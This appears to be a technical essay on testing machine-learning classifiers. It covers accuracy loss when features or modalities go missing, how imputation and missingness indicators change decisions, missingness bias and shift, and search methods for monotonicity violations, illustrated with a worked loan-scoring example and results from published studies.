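Tree models generally lost more accuracy than neural networks. With 40% of the features removed, the three tree models lost 17% of their accuracy on average and the 18 neural networks lost 8%. On the datasets with more labels, the tree models lost between 50% and 55% once every feature was removed, compared with 36% for the plain network. But model type didn't fully determine the loss. CatBoost held up much better than the other two tree models, and ModernNCA, a neural network, had the largest loss of any model with 40% of the features removed.

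The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the trees. A more accurate model can lose more accuracy before it does no better than guessing, which was the problem with the relative corruption error too. XGBoost and LightGBM also have their own ways of handling missing values, and filling in the mean bypasses them.

I would not expect a tester to need the column for 100% removal in practice, but it is a good check on the experiment.

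When every feature is replaced by its mean, all the test rows look the same, so a classifier gives them all one label and its accuracy can't exceed the frequency of the most common label. TabLLM lost only 8% of its accuracy, yet it ranked ninth of 24 on complete data, which suggests it had done more than barely beat a constant guess there. UniPredict's loss of 9.4% raises the same doubt. Someone should check both figures before relying on them.

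### Two rules of thumb

Cheng and colleagues conclude that damage grows linearly with the importance of the removed features, which would save testers a lot of work if it held generally. Across their experiments, the loss had a correlation of 0.74 with the summed correlations of the removed features. That accounts for about 55% of the variation in loss (0.74²), and some of that must come simply from removing more features, which does more harm.

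The paper's own figures don't look very linear. When features are removed in random order, the last fifth is on average as important as the first, so a linear rule predicts the same loss for both. The plain network lost 2.4% of its accuracy with the first fifth and a further 8.6% with the last, probably because the remaining features can make up for the first few removals but not for the later ones. XGBoost instead lost the most accuracy between 20% and 40% removal.

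Correlation is also a limited measure of importance. Blood pressure can be dangerous when it is very high or very low, and such a feature may have no correlation with death. Cheng and colleagues compared four importance measures and found Kendall's τ between 0.49 and 0.61, which means that two measures put about 75% to 80% of feature pairs in the same order. A tester who removes the most important features first could therefore get a different curve with another measure. Ranking by correlation is still useful for deciding what to test first, since removing a single strongly correlated feature usually did more harm than removing a weakly correlated one, which sometimes even helped.

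The other conclusion is that models with good accuracy on complete data also tend to do better with features missing. This holds when few features are removed. With 20% of the features gone, rank correlations calculated from the published rankings are 0.60 for datasets with two labels and 0.91 for those with more. At 80%, they are −0.05 and 0.03, so the ranking on complete data doesn't help predict the ranking with features missing. For datasets where the model predicts a number, the correlation at 80% is still 0.66. A lender who expects to lose one feature in five could reasonably start with the most accurate models, but would still have to test them, because ModernNCA ranked first for accuracy on complete two-label data but 22nd after losing a fifth of the features.

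### Losing a whole sensor or data type

Some classifiers combine several types of data, called modalities, such as text and images or the signals of several sensors. In these classifiers, a single fault can remove hundreds of values at once.

Part of the damage is unavoidable because the missing data contained information. To find out how much, a tester can train a second classifier without the missing modality. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do More Modalities Always Help?* for 27 pairs of models and datasets with text and images. Removing the images lowered the text-and-image models' F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, by an average of 4.74 points (range 0.08 to 20.29). In 26 of the 27 pairs, the text-and-image model did worse without its images than a model trained on text alone. So some of the loss comes from the model having learned to rely on both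 modalities together, and a lender or hospital could avoid that part by keeping a simpler classifier, trained without the missing modality, as a backup.

The same comparison works for tabular data. Cheng and colleagues also trained models directly on the reduced set of features, and these beat the models that were trained on all the features and had some removed afterward.

Losing some channels entirely usually does more damage than losing the same share of every channel. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine medical and wearable-sensor datasets, removing either whole channels or stretches of time within each channel, at rates of 20% and 50%. Removing whole channels did more damage on seven of the nine datasets. On sleep recordings, for example, one model's AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.870 when half the channels were missing and to 0.927 when half of each channel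 was missing.

These losses are probably smaller than those of a model trained on complete data, because Zheng and colleagues trained the models on data with the same kind and rate of gaps. In a separate experiment, three models trained on complete heart recordings were tested with half of the channels missing, and their AUC fell by 0.013, 0.033 and 0.071. The same designs lost 0.006, 0.014 and 0.046 on that test dataset after training with gaps. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

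Removing features independently at random also rarely imitates a broken sensor. One of the nine datasets has 30 channels from five body-worn sensors, with six channels per sensor. If each channel is removed with a probability of one half, all six channels of a given sensor disappear together only once in 64 cases. Zheng and colleagues list such linked failures as an open problem, and *MissMAC-Bench* (2026), an emotion recognition benchmark, also leaves linked patterns to future work. A tester who knows which channels belong to each sensor can remove all six together.

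### Training with features missing

The usual remedy is to train the classifier with features missing. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) develops an early version for linear classifiers, which score a label by adding up contributions from the features. Suppose three features contribute 4, −0.5 and −0.5 towards the correct label. The total is 3, but without the first feature it is −1 and the predicted label flips. If each feature contributes 1, the total is still 3, but deleting any one feature leaves 2 and the label stays the same. Training aims to find weights that produce the second pattern.

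Globerson and Roweis's method assumes that an opponent deletes up to K features from each training example and always picks the most damaging ones. Because the score is a sum, it is easy to identify these as the K features that contribute most to the correct label. Training then minimises the errors made after the deletions. The two researchers preferred the worst case to random deletion because nobody knows in advance how features will disappear.

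They tested it on handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit and up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted at random. Its error rate rose more slowly than a standard linear classifier's. On a public spam dataset, the method did better even with no words deleted, perhaps because the standard classifier had overfitted the small training set. On one author's email, it did better with up to 20 words deleted, but beyond that neither method beat always guessing the more common label.

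The method takes much more computing time than the standard classifier. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, it has to solve for roughly a million variables, compared with about 2,000. The shortcut for finding the worst features to lose also doesn't work for a neural network, because the network's score isn't a simple sum. Developers of neural networks therefore mostly hide features at random during training, choosing a new set each time an example comes up. When the input has several modalities, they hide a whole modality at once, which is called modality dropout.

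Dropout can lower accuracy on complete inputs. *AffectVerse* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, reports this trade-off at different dropout rates. Without dropout, the model scored 5.12 points lower when a modality was missing. A dropout rate of 0.15 cut this gap by 63% and lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57 points. A rate of 0.30 cut the gap to 0.66 points but lowered the score on complete inputs by 1.95 points.

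The smallest gap isn't the best result here. If the gap is the difference between the two scores, then on inputs with a missing modality the rate of 0.15 gained 2.66 points over no dropout, and the rate of 0.30 gained only 2.51. The higher rate narrowed the gap further only by making complete inputs worse. A developer can also work out when dropout pays. At a rate of 0.15, the gain outweighs the cost if more than about 18% of inputs arrive with a modality missing:

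0.57 / (0.57 + 2.66) ≈ 0.18

At a rate of 0.30, that share is about 44%.

Other experiments differ on how much training with dropout reduces performance on complete data. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) found that a medical classifier trained with dropout had a balanced accuracy (the average over the labels) of 0.45 on complete data, while the best methods reached about 0.49. When only a quarter of the training cases were complete, the dropout model still scored 0.44, while ordinary training fell to 0.38. *PULSE* (2026), which classifies daily activities from four types of sensor, found no loss on complete data. Dropout raised F1 by 0.056 when motion capture was missing, and the change of +0.019 on complete inputs was not significant. However, with only five rounds of testing, a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

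For tabular data, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of training on data with missing values. XGBoost trained on complete data had an average AUC of 91.17% on complete test data and 75.33% with 30% of the values missing at random. After training on data with 30% missing, it scored 89.65% and 86.16% on the same tests, a drop of 1.5 points on complete data and a gain of almost 11 on incomplete data. For SAINT, the neural network, the drop was 1.4 points and the gain was 3.5. Some of the drop is due to lost information, because the missing training values were never available, whereas hiding values at random during training lets the network see every value eventually.

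*Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) points out a less obvious drawback of random hiding. If every training row has something hidden, the network is never trained on complete rows, so the complete rows it receives in use are unlike its training data. Even mild hiding has nearly this effect in a wide table. If each of 30 features has a 10% chance of being hidden, only about 4% of training rows are complete (0.9³⁰).

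Lee and colleagues' own method trains on both complete and incomplete rows. It uses each row as it is and again with some values hidden, and trains the network to make the same prediction for both versions. Trained on complete data, it scored 91.88% on complete test data and 87.58% with 30% of values missing at random, beating XGBoost on both. Removing either of the two loss terms that use the copy with hidden values lowered the score on complete data, to 90.81% or 91.35%. Hiding too many values during training also made the results worse.

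More elaborate methods don't necessarily help. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) compared three specialised methods for missing modalities with a simple baseline on hospital data, and they did not reliably beat it at any rate of missing data. For the lender, it is probably more useful to train the network with the combinations of features hidden that tend to go missing together. If the credit bureau's features always disappear together, some training examples should hide all of them at once, and the test should include at least one combination of missing features that did not occur in training.

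## Choosing what stands in for a missing value

Since a network can't run with an empty input, every missing-feature test also tests the substitute, and a different substitute can reverse the decision.

### One applicant, several substitutes

The applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.6 scores 1.0 and gets the loan. Now suppose the income is missing.

The crudest substitute is zero, which represents the training mean if the software inserts it after standardisation but zero euros if it does so before. Inserting zero before standardisation treats every applicant with a missing debt figure as debt-free, giving them a standardised debt of −1.5. An applicant with an average income and a missing debt figure would then score 1.5 and get the loan, whereas the training mean would give a score of 0 and a refusal.

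With the training mean in place of the missing income, the score is −0.6 and the classifier refuses. Regression imputation instead predicts the missing value from the features that are present. If training applicants with a debt of 0.6 have an average income of 0.6, the score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6 and the classifier approves. (The relation between debt and income would have to be curved. For standardised features, the slope of a straight-line fit is the correlation, which would have to be 1 here.)

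Multiple imputation draws several plausible values instead of one. Suppose it draws incomes of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, which also average 0.6. The scores are −0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2.

| Substitute for the missing income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Regression on debt | 0.6 | Approve |
| Multiple imputation, average score | 0.48 | Refuse |
| Multiple imputation, majority of decisions | 3 of 5 above 0.5 | Approve |

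The average score is lower than the score at the average income because low incomes lower this applicant's score more than high incomes raise it. A test report that mentions only "multiple imputation" therefore leaves the decision undetermined.

Multiple imputation is also awkward to use on new cases. Statisticians developed it to estimate a model's parameters, and for that purpose the imputation has to use the outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. Nobody knows that outcome when someone applies for a loan. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) concludes that the method generally can't be applied to a single new case, although adapted versions exist.

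A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when the income is missing and 0 otherwise. The developer fills the gap with the mean, adds the indicator and retrains. If the indicator gets a weight of 1.2, the applicant scores −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6 and gets the loan. However, someone with the same debt and a true income of 0 would score −0.6 by reporting it, but can also get the loan by leaving it out. The regression value has the same drawback, so using either one rewards applicants for hiding a low income.

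The last option is to train a separate model, called a pattern sub-model, for each combination of available features, so no substitute is needed. With two features there are four models: one for applicants with both, one for those with only income, one for those with only debt, and one for those with neither, which gives them all the same prediction. Each is trained on applicants with the same features missing, so with enough data it predicts well whatever the missingness mechanism. With many features, though, there are far too many combinations, and rare ones have too few examples to learn from. A lender could still manage the 32 models needed to cover every combination of five data sources being available or unavailable.

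### Better guesses, similar predictions

Guessing a missing value more accurately often improves the prediction only slightly. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random in 19 datasets where the task was to predict a number. They compared filling in the mean with three more elaborate methods, and trained a plain neural network, SAINT and XGBoost on the filled-in data, with and without indicators.

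Better imputation helped the plain network most and barely helped XGBoost, the strongest predictor. Adding indicators further reduced the benefit of better imputation. The combination of XGBoost, indicators and imputation by random forest beat the others on only four of the 19 datasets. Indicators also improved predictions when values were missing completely at random, which is surprising because such gaps contain no information about the outcome.

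The mean can work well because a flexible model can learn to recognise it. Hardly any applicant has an income of exactly 0.000, the mean on the standardised scale, so a network trained on filled-in data can learn that this value means "missing". The loan classifier was trained on complete data, so it treats 0 as an average income. The models in TabFSBench were also trained on complete data, so their losses don't show how well the mean works after training on it.

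Language models are now good at filling in missing values. *Data Language Models* (2026) compared methods on 20 datasets and found average errors of 0.235 to 0.296 on a normalised scale for general models such as Gemini 3.0 Flash, against 0.302 to 0.424 for classical statistical methods. Some of this advantage may come from public datasets in the models' training data. Le Morvan and Varoquaux's results suggest that the improvement would change few predictions if the classifier trains on the filled-in data. Accurate filling-in probably matters more for a classifier trained only on complete data.

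With any method, the tester should compute the fill values from the training data and keep them fixed. Le Morvan and Varoquaux criticise earlier benchmarks for not doing this. Some fitted the imputation method on training and test data together, which leaks information about the test set. Another fitted it separately on each, so the same gap could be filled differently in training and testing.

### Reacting to the blank

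Images have no natural "average" patch, so testers often paint the missing part black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can badly distort a test. The researchers removed 16 × 16 pixel squares from ImageNet photographs and compared a ResNet-50, which received black squares in their place, with a vision transformer, for which they could leave the patches out entirely.

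As the researchers blacked out more squares, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Scattered black squares make a photograph of a flatworm look a bit like a crossword. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's predictions were mostly unrelated to the original subject. They also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant regions first, so lost information can't explain most of the damage. The transformer mostly kept its original label, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one.

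Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. Their experiment changed both the type of network and the method of removal, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much each mattered. But they also retrained the ResNet with half the squares removed at random, and its predictions became much more stable. A large part of the problem was evidently that the original ResNet hadn't been trained on images with black squares.

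Researchers measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each label before and after the removal. If p is a label's share on complete inputs and q its share on blanked ones, then

missingness bias = sum over labels of q · ln(q/p)

Suppose a lender's classifier approves 60% of complete applications and 30% of the same applications with values blanked. The bias is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.18. It would be 0 if the approval rate stayed at 60%, even if blanking values turned 100 approvals into refusals and 100 refusals into approvals. A tester should therefore also report the flip rate, the share of applications whose decision changes.

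Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a simple remedy called MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction, Wz + b, to its scores z. MCal fits W and b on pairs of complete and blanked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the blanked input matches the network's original prediction for the complete one. This needs no correct labels, and with two classes it fits only six numbers. Because the bias grows with the share of missing features, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each removal rate.

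MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088 on one medical imaging dataset and from 0.102 to about 0.00002 on one tabular dataset, without lowering accuracy. On brain scans, retraining the network on blanked images worked better than MCal. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets, so built-in support doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

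The correction can't recover lost information. Two applicants with the same score after their missing values are filled in get the same corrected score, however different their true incomes are. A lender who tests with MCal also has to deploy it, because otherwise the test results apply to a different system from the one in use.

Whether missingness bias is an error in the test depends on what the test is for. Someone measuring how much a classifier relies on one part of an image should remove the bias, because the black square adds an effect of its own. But if a broken camera sends black squares to the deployed network, users will get the answer "crossword puzzle", and the test should count it as a failure.

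### Zeros that are real

A zero in a table may mean "none" or "not measured", and replacing a zero that means "none" can do more harm than deleting a column. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, tested this on six datasets of gut bacteria, where each feature is the share of one species and most entries are zero. They used two tree-based models and four tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that read labelled examples alongside each new case. The researchers altered only the new cases, and in those they left the features that best predicted disease unchanged.

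Deleting up to half of the species, the most abundant first, usually did little harm. The worst drop in AUC was 13 points, and on one diabetes dataset the two tree models improved by an average of 7.4 and 5.9 points. Replacing zeros with values the same species had in other samples never helped significantly. It lowered one network's AUC by up to 32 points and made all six models significantly worse on another diabetes dataset. Each substituted value was plausible by itself, but the full rows no longer resembled the examples the networks were comparing them with.

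The two treatments were not equally strong, though. At its highest setting, the filling left only about 1% of values at zero, so it altered most of a typical row. Perciballi and colleagues also point out that a species the laboratory missed would more likely be present at a very low level than a typical one, so their substitute values are probably too large.

Individual decisions can be unstable even when the average loss is mild. On a dataset for inflammatory bowel disease, deletion changed the predicted label for up to about 55% of patients. The dataset's small size and imbalance, with 25 cases of one label and 85 of the other, may exaggerate this figure.

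The same ambiguity arises for the lender with a field such as "number of missed payments", where a zero may mean a clean record or no record. The tester should find out which it means before running any removal test.

### Matching the test to the deployed system

A tester might fill in missing values with regression estimates while the lender's website fills them in with the mean. The test would then record an approval for the applicant above, even though the website would reject her application.

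Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated how such mismatches affect performance estimates for medical risk models. Each simulated population had 200,000 people, half used to build the model and half to validate it. The models had two predictors, one of which was sometimes missing. Across 600 scenarios, they varied the share of missing values (10%, 20% or 50%), the missingness mechanism and the strength of the relationships. They then compared each model's measured performance under one way of handling missing values with its performance under the way planned for deployment.

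When the deployed system accepted missing values, only validation that handled them with the same method was reliably unbiased. This is true by definition, as Tsvetanova and colleagues acknowledge, because they defined bias as the difference between validation and deployment results. The more informative finding is that other methods, even closely related ones, generally produced different results. The bias also depended mainly on how the validation data were filled, and much less on how the developers had handled missing values when building the model. A hospital that adopts someone else's model should therefore validate it with the method it plans to use in deployment.

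If the deployed system will require complete data, the best choice is instead multiple imputation that uses the known outcomes. It gave unbiased estimates under most missingness mechanisms, since it is designed to recover the results that complete data would have given. Like every other method, it failed when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself.

This mismatch occurs in practice. QRISK, a widely used British model of heart disease risk, was developed with multiple imputation, but doctors use it with average values in place of missing ones. Tsvetanova and colleagues think there should ideally be two models, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones.

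The study also compared the methods on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Regression and multiple imputation gave similar estimates, while mean imputation and pattern sub-models differed clearly from both. All the models were logistic regressions, so the size of the bias may be different for neural networks, but the reason for matching the methods is the same.

For the lender, "complete data only" could mean two things. If staff ask each applicant for the missing income before running the classifier, it will eventually score everyone, so the test should estimate its performance on everyone. If staff decide incomplete applications themselves, the classifier scores only applicants whose forms were complete from the start, so the test should use only those.

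### When gaps start to mean something else

Even a perfectly matched test can go out of date when people change how they record data. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, found that a regional healthcare provider had marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. According to public data, the true share of adults in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many of the rest had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would jump even if the patients stayed the same.

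They call this missingness shift: the features and outcomes keep the same relationship, but the process that creates gaps changes. It can be very damaging when the data don't distinguish a gap from a true zero. Take three independent random numbers x₁, u and v, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x₂ = −3x₁ + u and y = 3x₁ + x₂ + v

With both features available, the best prediction of y is 3x₁ + x₂. If a new record system drops x₁ and enters 0 instead, the model predicts x₂, and its error is 3x₁ + v, which has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Always predicting the average would give a fifth of that squared error, because y equals u + v and has a variance of 2. Without x₁, the best weight for x₂ falls from 1 to 0.1.

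Missing-value indicators help if values go missing at random or if their absence depends only on features that are always present. Then the best prediction for each combination of values and indicators stays the same, and only the frequency of each combination changes. The training data must still include such gaps, because otherwise the indicator's weight is arbitrary.

A missing value is harder to handle when the fact that it is missing is itself informative. Catoire and colleagues give the example of predicting brain injury from a patient's use of anticoagulants. A patient with a serious head injury may be unable to list their medicines, so a missing answer is evidence of injury. A model that uses this evidence predicts better at first. If the hospital later gets the list from pharmacies automatically, a missing answer no longer suggests an injury, and the model will overestimate the risk.

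Developers therefore often discard the pattern of missing values, hoping that the model will transfer better to other hospitals. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) found that discarding it made transfer worse in intensive care data. They trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend patients, for whom staff order tests differently. Ignoring which of 21 laboratory tests doctors had ordered, and when, harmed both prediction and transfer. Their own network, which learned to predict the ordering of tests along with survival, transferred better. But the change from weekdays to weekends within one hospital is fairly mild, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals with entirely different rules for ordering tests.

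Suppose 500 of a lender's applicants leave the income field blank each year, nearly all of them self-employed people with good records, and 4% of them default. A new web form makes the field optional, and another 1,500 applicants a year skip it, 12% of whom default. The default rate among applicants who leave the field blank rises to (20 + 180) / 2,000 = 10%, but a classifier with a missing-value indicator still associates a blank with a 4% risk. Repeating the test with different groups leaving the field blank would reveal the error before the form changes.

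### Error codes that pass for data

Sometimes nobody chooses the substitute. *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* (Colyer) recounts an example from *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), based on a real outage at Google. A model was retrained every day on the previous day's queries. An upstream request for data began to fail for some queries and returned the error code −1. Since −1 was also a valid value for that feature, nothing looked wrong. The faulty values reached the running model and then entered the next day's training data, so the model learned −1 as a normal value. It performed worse on the affected queries.

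The loan classifier would be just as vulnerable. If the credit bureau's connection fails and returns a debt of −€1, standardisation turns it into −1.5, practically the same as no debt. The applicant with an income of 0.8 would score 3.1, whatever she owed. A check that rejects negative debts would catch this error, but no range check would have caught Google's.

Google's solution was to compare each value's share of the data in two batches and raise an alarm if any share changes by more than a set limit, such as one percentage point. The alarm identifies the value responsible, which in the outage would have been −1. If 300 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications arrived with a debt of −1, that value's share would rise from 0% to 3% and trigger the alarm. If the fault affected only one broker with 60 applications, the share would rise to only 0.6%, too little to trigger the alarm, so the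 lender should also run the check for each broker separately.

To prepare for such faults, a tester can ask the engineers what each data source returns when it fails, which may be −1, 0, 999 or yesterday's value. The tester should then run the classifier with each of those values, as well as with the substitute given in the design documents.

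## Searching for monotonicity violations

A monotonicity test checks whether the classifier puts two inputs in the right order. Both inputs may be accurate, unlike in a test with noise or missing values.

### Three definitions

Sharma and Wehrheim define several versions of the property. The usual one, which they call weak monotonicity, changes one feature *i* and holds the others fixed. If M(x) is the model's output for input x, then

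if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other features are equal, then M(x) ≤ M(x′)

Strong monotonicity drops the condition on the other features, so the output must not fall when xᵢ rises or stays the same, whatever else changes. This is rarely desirable, because it stops the model from using any feature except xᵢ. If xᵢ is income, for example, two applicants with the same income must get the same output however much they owe, since neither output may be lower than the other.

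Weak group monotonicity requires that the output not fall when no feature in a chosen set falls and all other features stay the same. For a feature like debt, where less is better, the tester reverses the sign first. A model that is weakly monotone in each feature of the set also meets the group requirement, because the features can rise one at a time. So if a pair of inputs that differ in several of these features violates the requirement, at least one of the single-feature steps between them does too, which makes it easy to find the feature responsible.

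Changing several features at once can hide a monotonicity violation. Raising income alone from 1 to 2 lowers the loan score by 1.0. If debt falls from 0.6 to −0.6 at the same time, the score rises from 1.4 to 1.6 and the pair shows no violation.

A test case is a pair of inputs that meets the condition, because a single input cannot violate monotonicity. The tester runs the model on both inputs, and the pair is a counterexample if the output is lower for x′ than for x. The test does not require correct labels.

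A model trained on monotone data can still violate monotonicity. Sharma and Wehrheim give an example with five bank customers, where longer contracts never go with smaller loans. A decision tree can fit all five customers perfectly and break this rule for others. For a customer with an income of $30,000, it predicts a high loan at a contract length of 9 and a medium loan at 10.

### The fault in the loan classifier

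With debt at 0.6, the loan score is −0.6 for any income below 0, rises to 1.4 at an income of 1, and then falls by 1 for each additional unit of income. The classifier approves an applicant with an income of 1, but if her income rises to 2, her score drops to 0.4 and the classifier rejects her.

How often a test notices this depends on how the tester makes the pairs. These are the shares for applicants with a debt of 0.6 whose incomes follow a standard normal distribution:

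| Pair | Score falls | Approval turns into refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Income raised by 0.1 | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| Income raised by 0.5 | 20.2% | 5.2% |
| Income raised by 1 | 25.2% | 15.5% |
| Income raised by 2 | 36.9% | 26.2% |
| Two random incomes, lower one first | 5.1% | 1.5% |

With steps of 0.1, the decision reverses only for applicants who start between 1.8 and 1.9. A tester who tries 100 random applicants and compares only the labels has a 49% chance of seeing no reversal. Comparing the same applicants' scores would practically always reveal the fault, so it is the better test when the tester has access to the scores.

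Random pairs of incomes reveal few violations because usually either both incomes are below 1, where the model's output is still rising, or the lower one is so low that the rise up to 1 outweighs the fall after it. Long steps reverse more decisions but produce incomes that hardly anyone has, so it makes sense to use several step lengths.

Comparing scores also requires a tolerance, because rounding can make a flat stretch look like a tiny fall. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) computes scores in double precision and counts a violation only if M(x′) < M(x) − ε for a stated small ε. The tolerance has to be much smaller than the falls that matter. With ε = 0.1, a test with steps of 0.1 would report no violations in the loan classifier, although the small falls add up to a full point between incomes of 1 and 2.

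### Random pairs and stepped records

Two records drawn independently can seldom be used to test monotonicity, because one must be at least as high as the other on every feature that should raise the score. With ten independent features of this kind, only about 0.2% of pairs (2/2¹⁰) meet this condition. Testers therefore draw one record and create the second from it by raising one or more of these features.

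Even simple random sampling can find many violations. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) reports a test of ten tree-based models at 10,000 random points each. The share of points with a violation ranged from 0.61% to 35.45%. But random points cover the whole feature space, including combinations of values that never occur, so these shares are a poor measure of how many real cases are affected.

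Starting from real records avoids much of this problem. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, did this with a tree-based XGBoost model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. They used data on 435 patients from a British trial and tested seven features for which clinical guidelines give a direction of risk. For each patient and feature, they changed the value to the next-worse one in the data, kept everything else fixed and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this for 50 versions of the model, each trained on a different part of the data.

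| Feature made worse | Predicted risk fell | Largest fall, percentage points | Correlation of feature value with SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 |
| Recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 |

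Part of the fault came from the data. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the mildest stage and 18.8% at the most severe, probably because sicker patients got stronger treatment, as with asthma and pneumonia. The violations for the number of tumours are more worrying, because the model reversed the direction in a fifth of the pairs even though more tumours went with more recurrence in the data.

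Ordinary validation did not reveal the reversal. A second model, constrained to follow the guidelines, did not have a significantly higher AUC than the faulty one (0.723 against 0.718). Rescaling the faulty model's probabilities to match the observed frequencies did not remove the reversal.

Abbas and colleagues also conclude that SHAP did not reveal the problem. SHAP is a popular method that splits a prediction into a contribution from each feature. Its usual plot, which ranks features by the size of their contributions, did look normal. But the last column of the table, which comes from the same study, has negative signs for the three worst features. A tester who checked the signs would have caught those three but missed the others. The number of tumours, for example, has a correlation of +0.84 even though it is reversed in a fifth of the pairs.

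Logistic regression was only slightly safer than XGBoost, reversing an average of 41.1% of pairs against 47.5%. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, so it gets that feature's direction either right for all patients or wrong for all of them. Testing one pair per feature, or checking the sign of the coefficient, is therefore enough to find a violation.

Tan compared several ways of pairing a simulated history of credit exposure with a copy in which exposure is higher, which must never lower the risk score. Tan raised values at random, one month at a time, or in whole blocks of months, or followed the gradient to find the most damaging increase. Two unconstrained recurrent networks, which process a history step by step, failed on about 40% of all pairs. With random increases alone, they failed on 8.6% to 13.7% of pairs when the simulated risk depended on peak exposure, and 31.9% to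 40.5% when it depended on exceeding a threshold.

The pooled 40% depends on the mix of random pairs and gradient searches Tan ran, so a tester should report a separate rate for each method. Gradient search doesn't work on tree-based models because their scores change in jumps. Tan marks it as not applicable to these models instead of recording zero violations, which would have made them look better than the evidence supports.

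### Spreading the pairs out

Purely random pairs tend to clump, leaving parts of the input space untested. Adaptive random testing reduces this by making each new pair as different as possible from the earlier ones. Sharma and Wehrheim measure the difference between two pairs by their lengths and midpoints:

distance = ½ · (difference in length) + ½ · (distance between midpoints)

The algorithm starts with 100 random pairs. It then generates 50 candidate pairs, keeps the one whose nearest existing pair is farthest away, and repeats until there are 1,000 pairs. This takes nearly 25 million distance calculations for only 2,000 runs of the model, so the method is worthwhile mainly when the model is slow or expensive to run.

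The method chooses pairs without using the model's outputs. Suppose the loan classifier's only existing pair has incomes of 0 and 1, and the two candidate pairs have incomes of 1 and 2 and of 1 and 1.1, all with debt at 0.6. The first candidate has the same length as the existing pair and a midpoint 1.0 away, so its distance is 0.5. The second is 0.9 shorter and its midpoint is 0.55 away, so its distance is 0.725. The algorithm keeps the second pair and discards the first, even though raising income from 1 to 2 changes the model's decision from approval to refusal.

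### Letting a decision tree choose the pairs

Sharma and Wehrheim's main proposal, verification-based testing, uses the model's answers to decide where to look. It works on any model, because it replaces the model with a decision tree that a solver can search exactly:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and record its labels. In their experiments, 90% of these inputs were random and 10% came from the training data.
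2. Train a decision tree to reproduce the labels.
3. Translate the tree into logical formulas and have a solver find a pair that violates monotonicity in the tree.
4. Produce more such pairs by forbidding values the solver has already used, or by reversing a condition in the tree so that the next pair takes a different branch.
5. Run the real model on all the pairs. If it violates monotonicity on any of them, that pair is a genuine counterexample and the search is over.
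6. If not, add the real model's labels for these pairs to the data and go back to step 2.

For the loan classifier at a debt of 0.6, suppose the recorded incomes nearest the upper limit are 1.75, which the classifier approves, and 1.95, which it refuses. The tree puts its boundary halfway, at 1.85, and the solver proposes incomes of 1.5 and 1.86. The real classifier scores 1.86 at 0.54 and approves it, so the proposal fails. Adding that result to the data moves the tree's boundary to 1.905, and the solver now proposes 1.5 and 1.91. The real classifier scores them at 0.9 and 0.49, so it approves the lower income and refuses the higher one.

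The result of the search depends on the first set of inputs. If no recorded income is above 1.9, the tree has no upper boundary, so the solver finds no violation and the search stops. With 100 incomes drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 5% of the time. In the experiments, the first tree was monotone for 7 of the 90 models.

Those 90 models came from training nine kinds of classifier on ten public datasets. Sharma and Wehrheim compared their method with adaptive random testing and with property-based testing, which uses a software library to generate random inputs that might violate a stated rule. Each method could test about 1,000 pairs per model, and the results are averages over ten runs.

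| Models in which the method found a violation | Verification-based | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 models | 68 | 58 | 42 |
| 10 neural networks | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 LightGBM models with monotonicity constraints | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is perhaps the most impressive, because verification-based testing found violations that LightGBM's constraints were supposed to rule out and that were too rare for either kind of random testing to find. Verification-based testing was also the fastest on every model and needed the fewest test pairs, though that count excludes the runs used to train the first tree.

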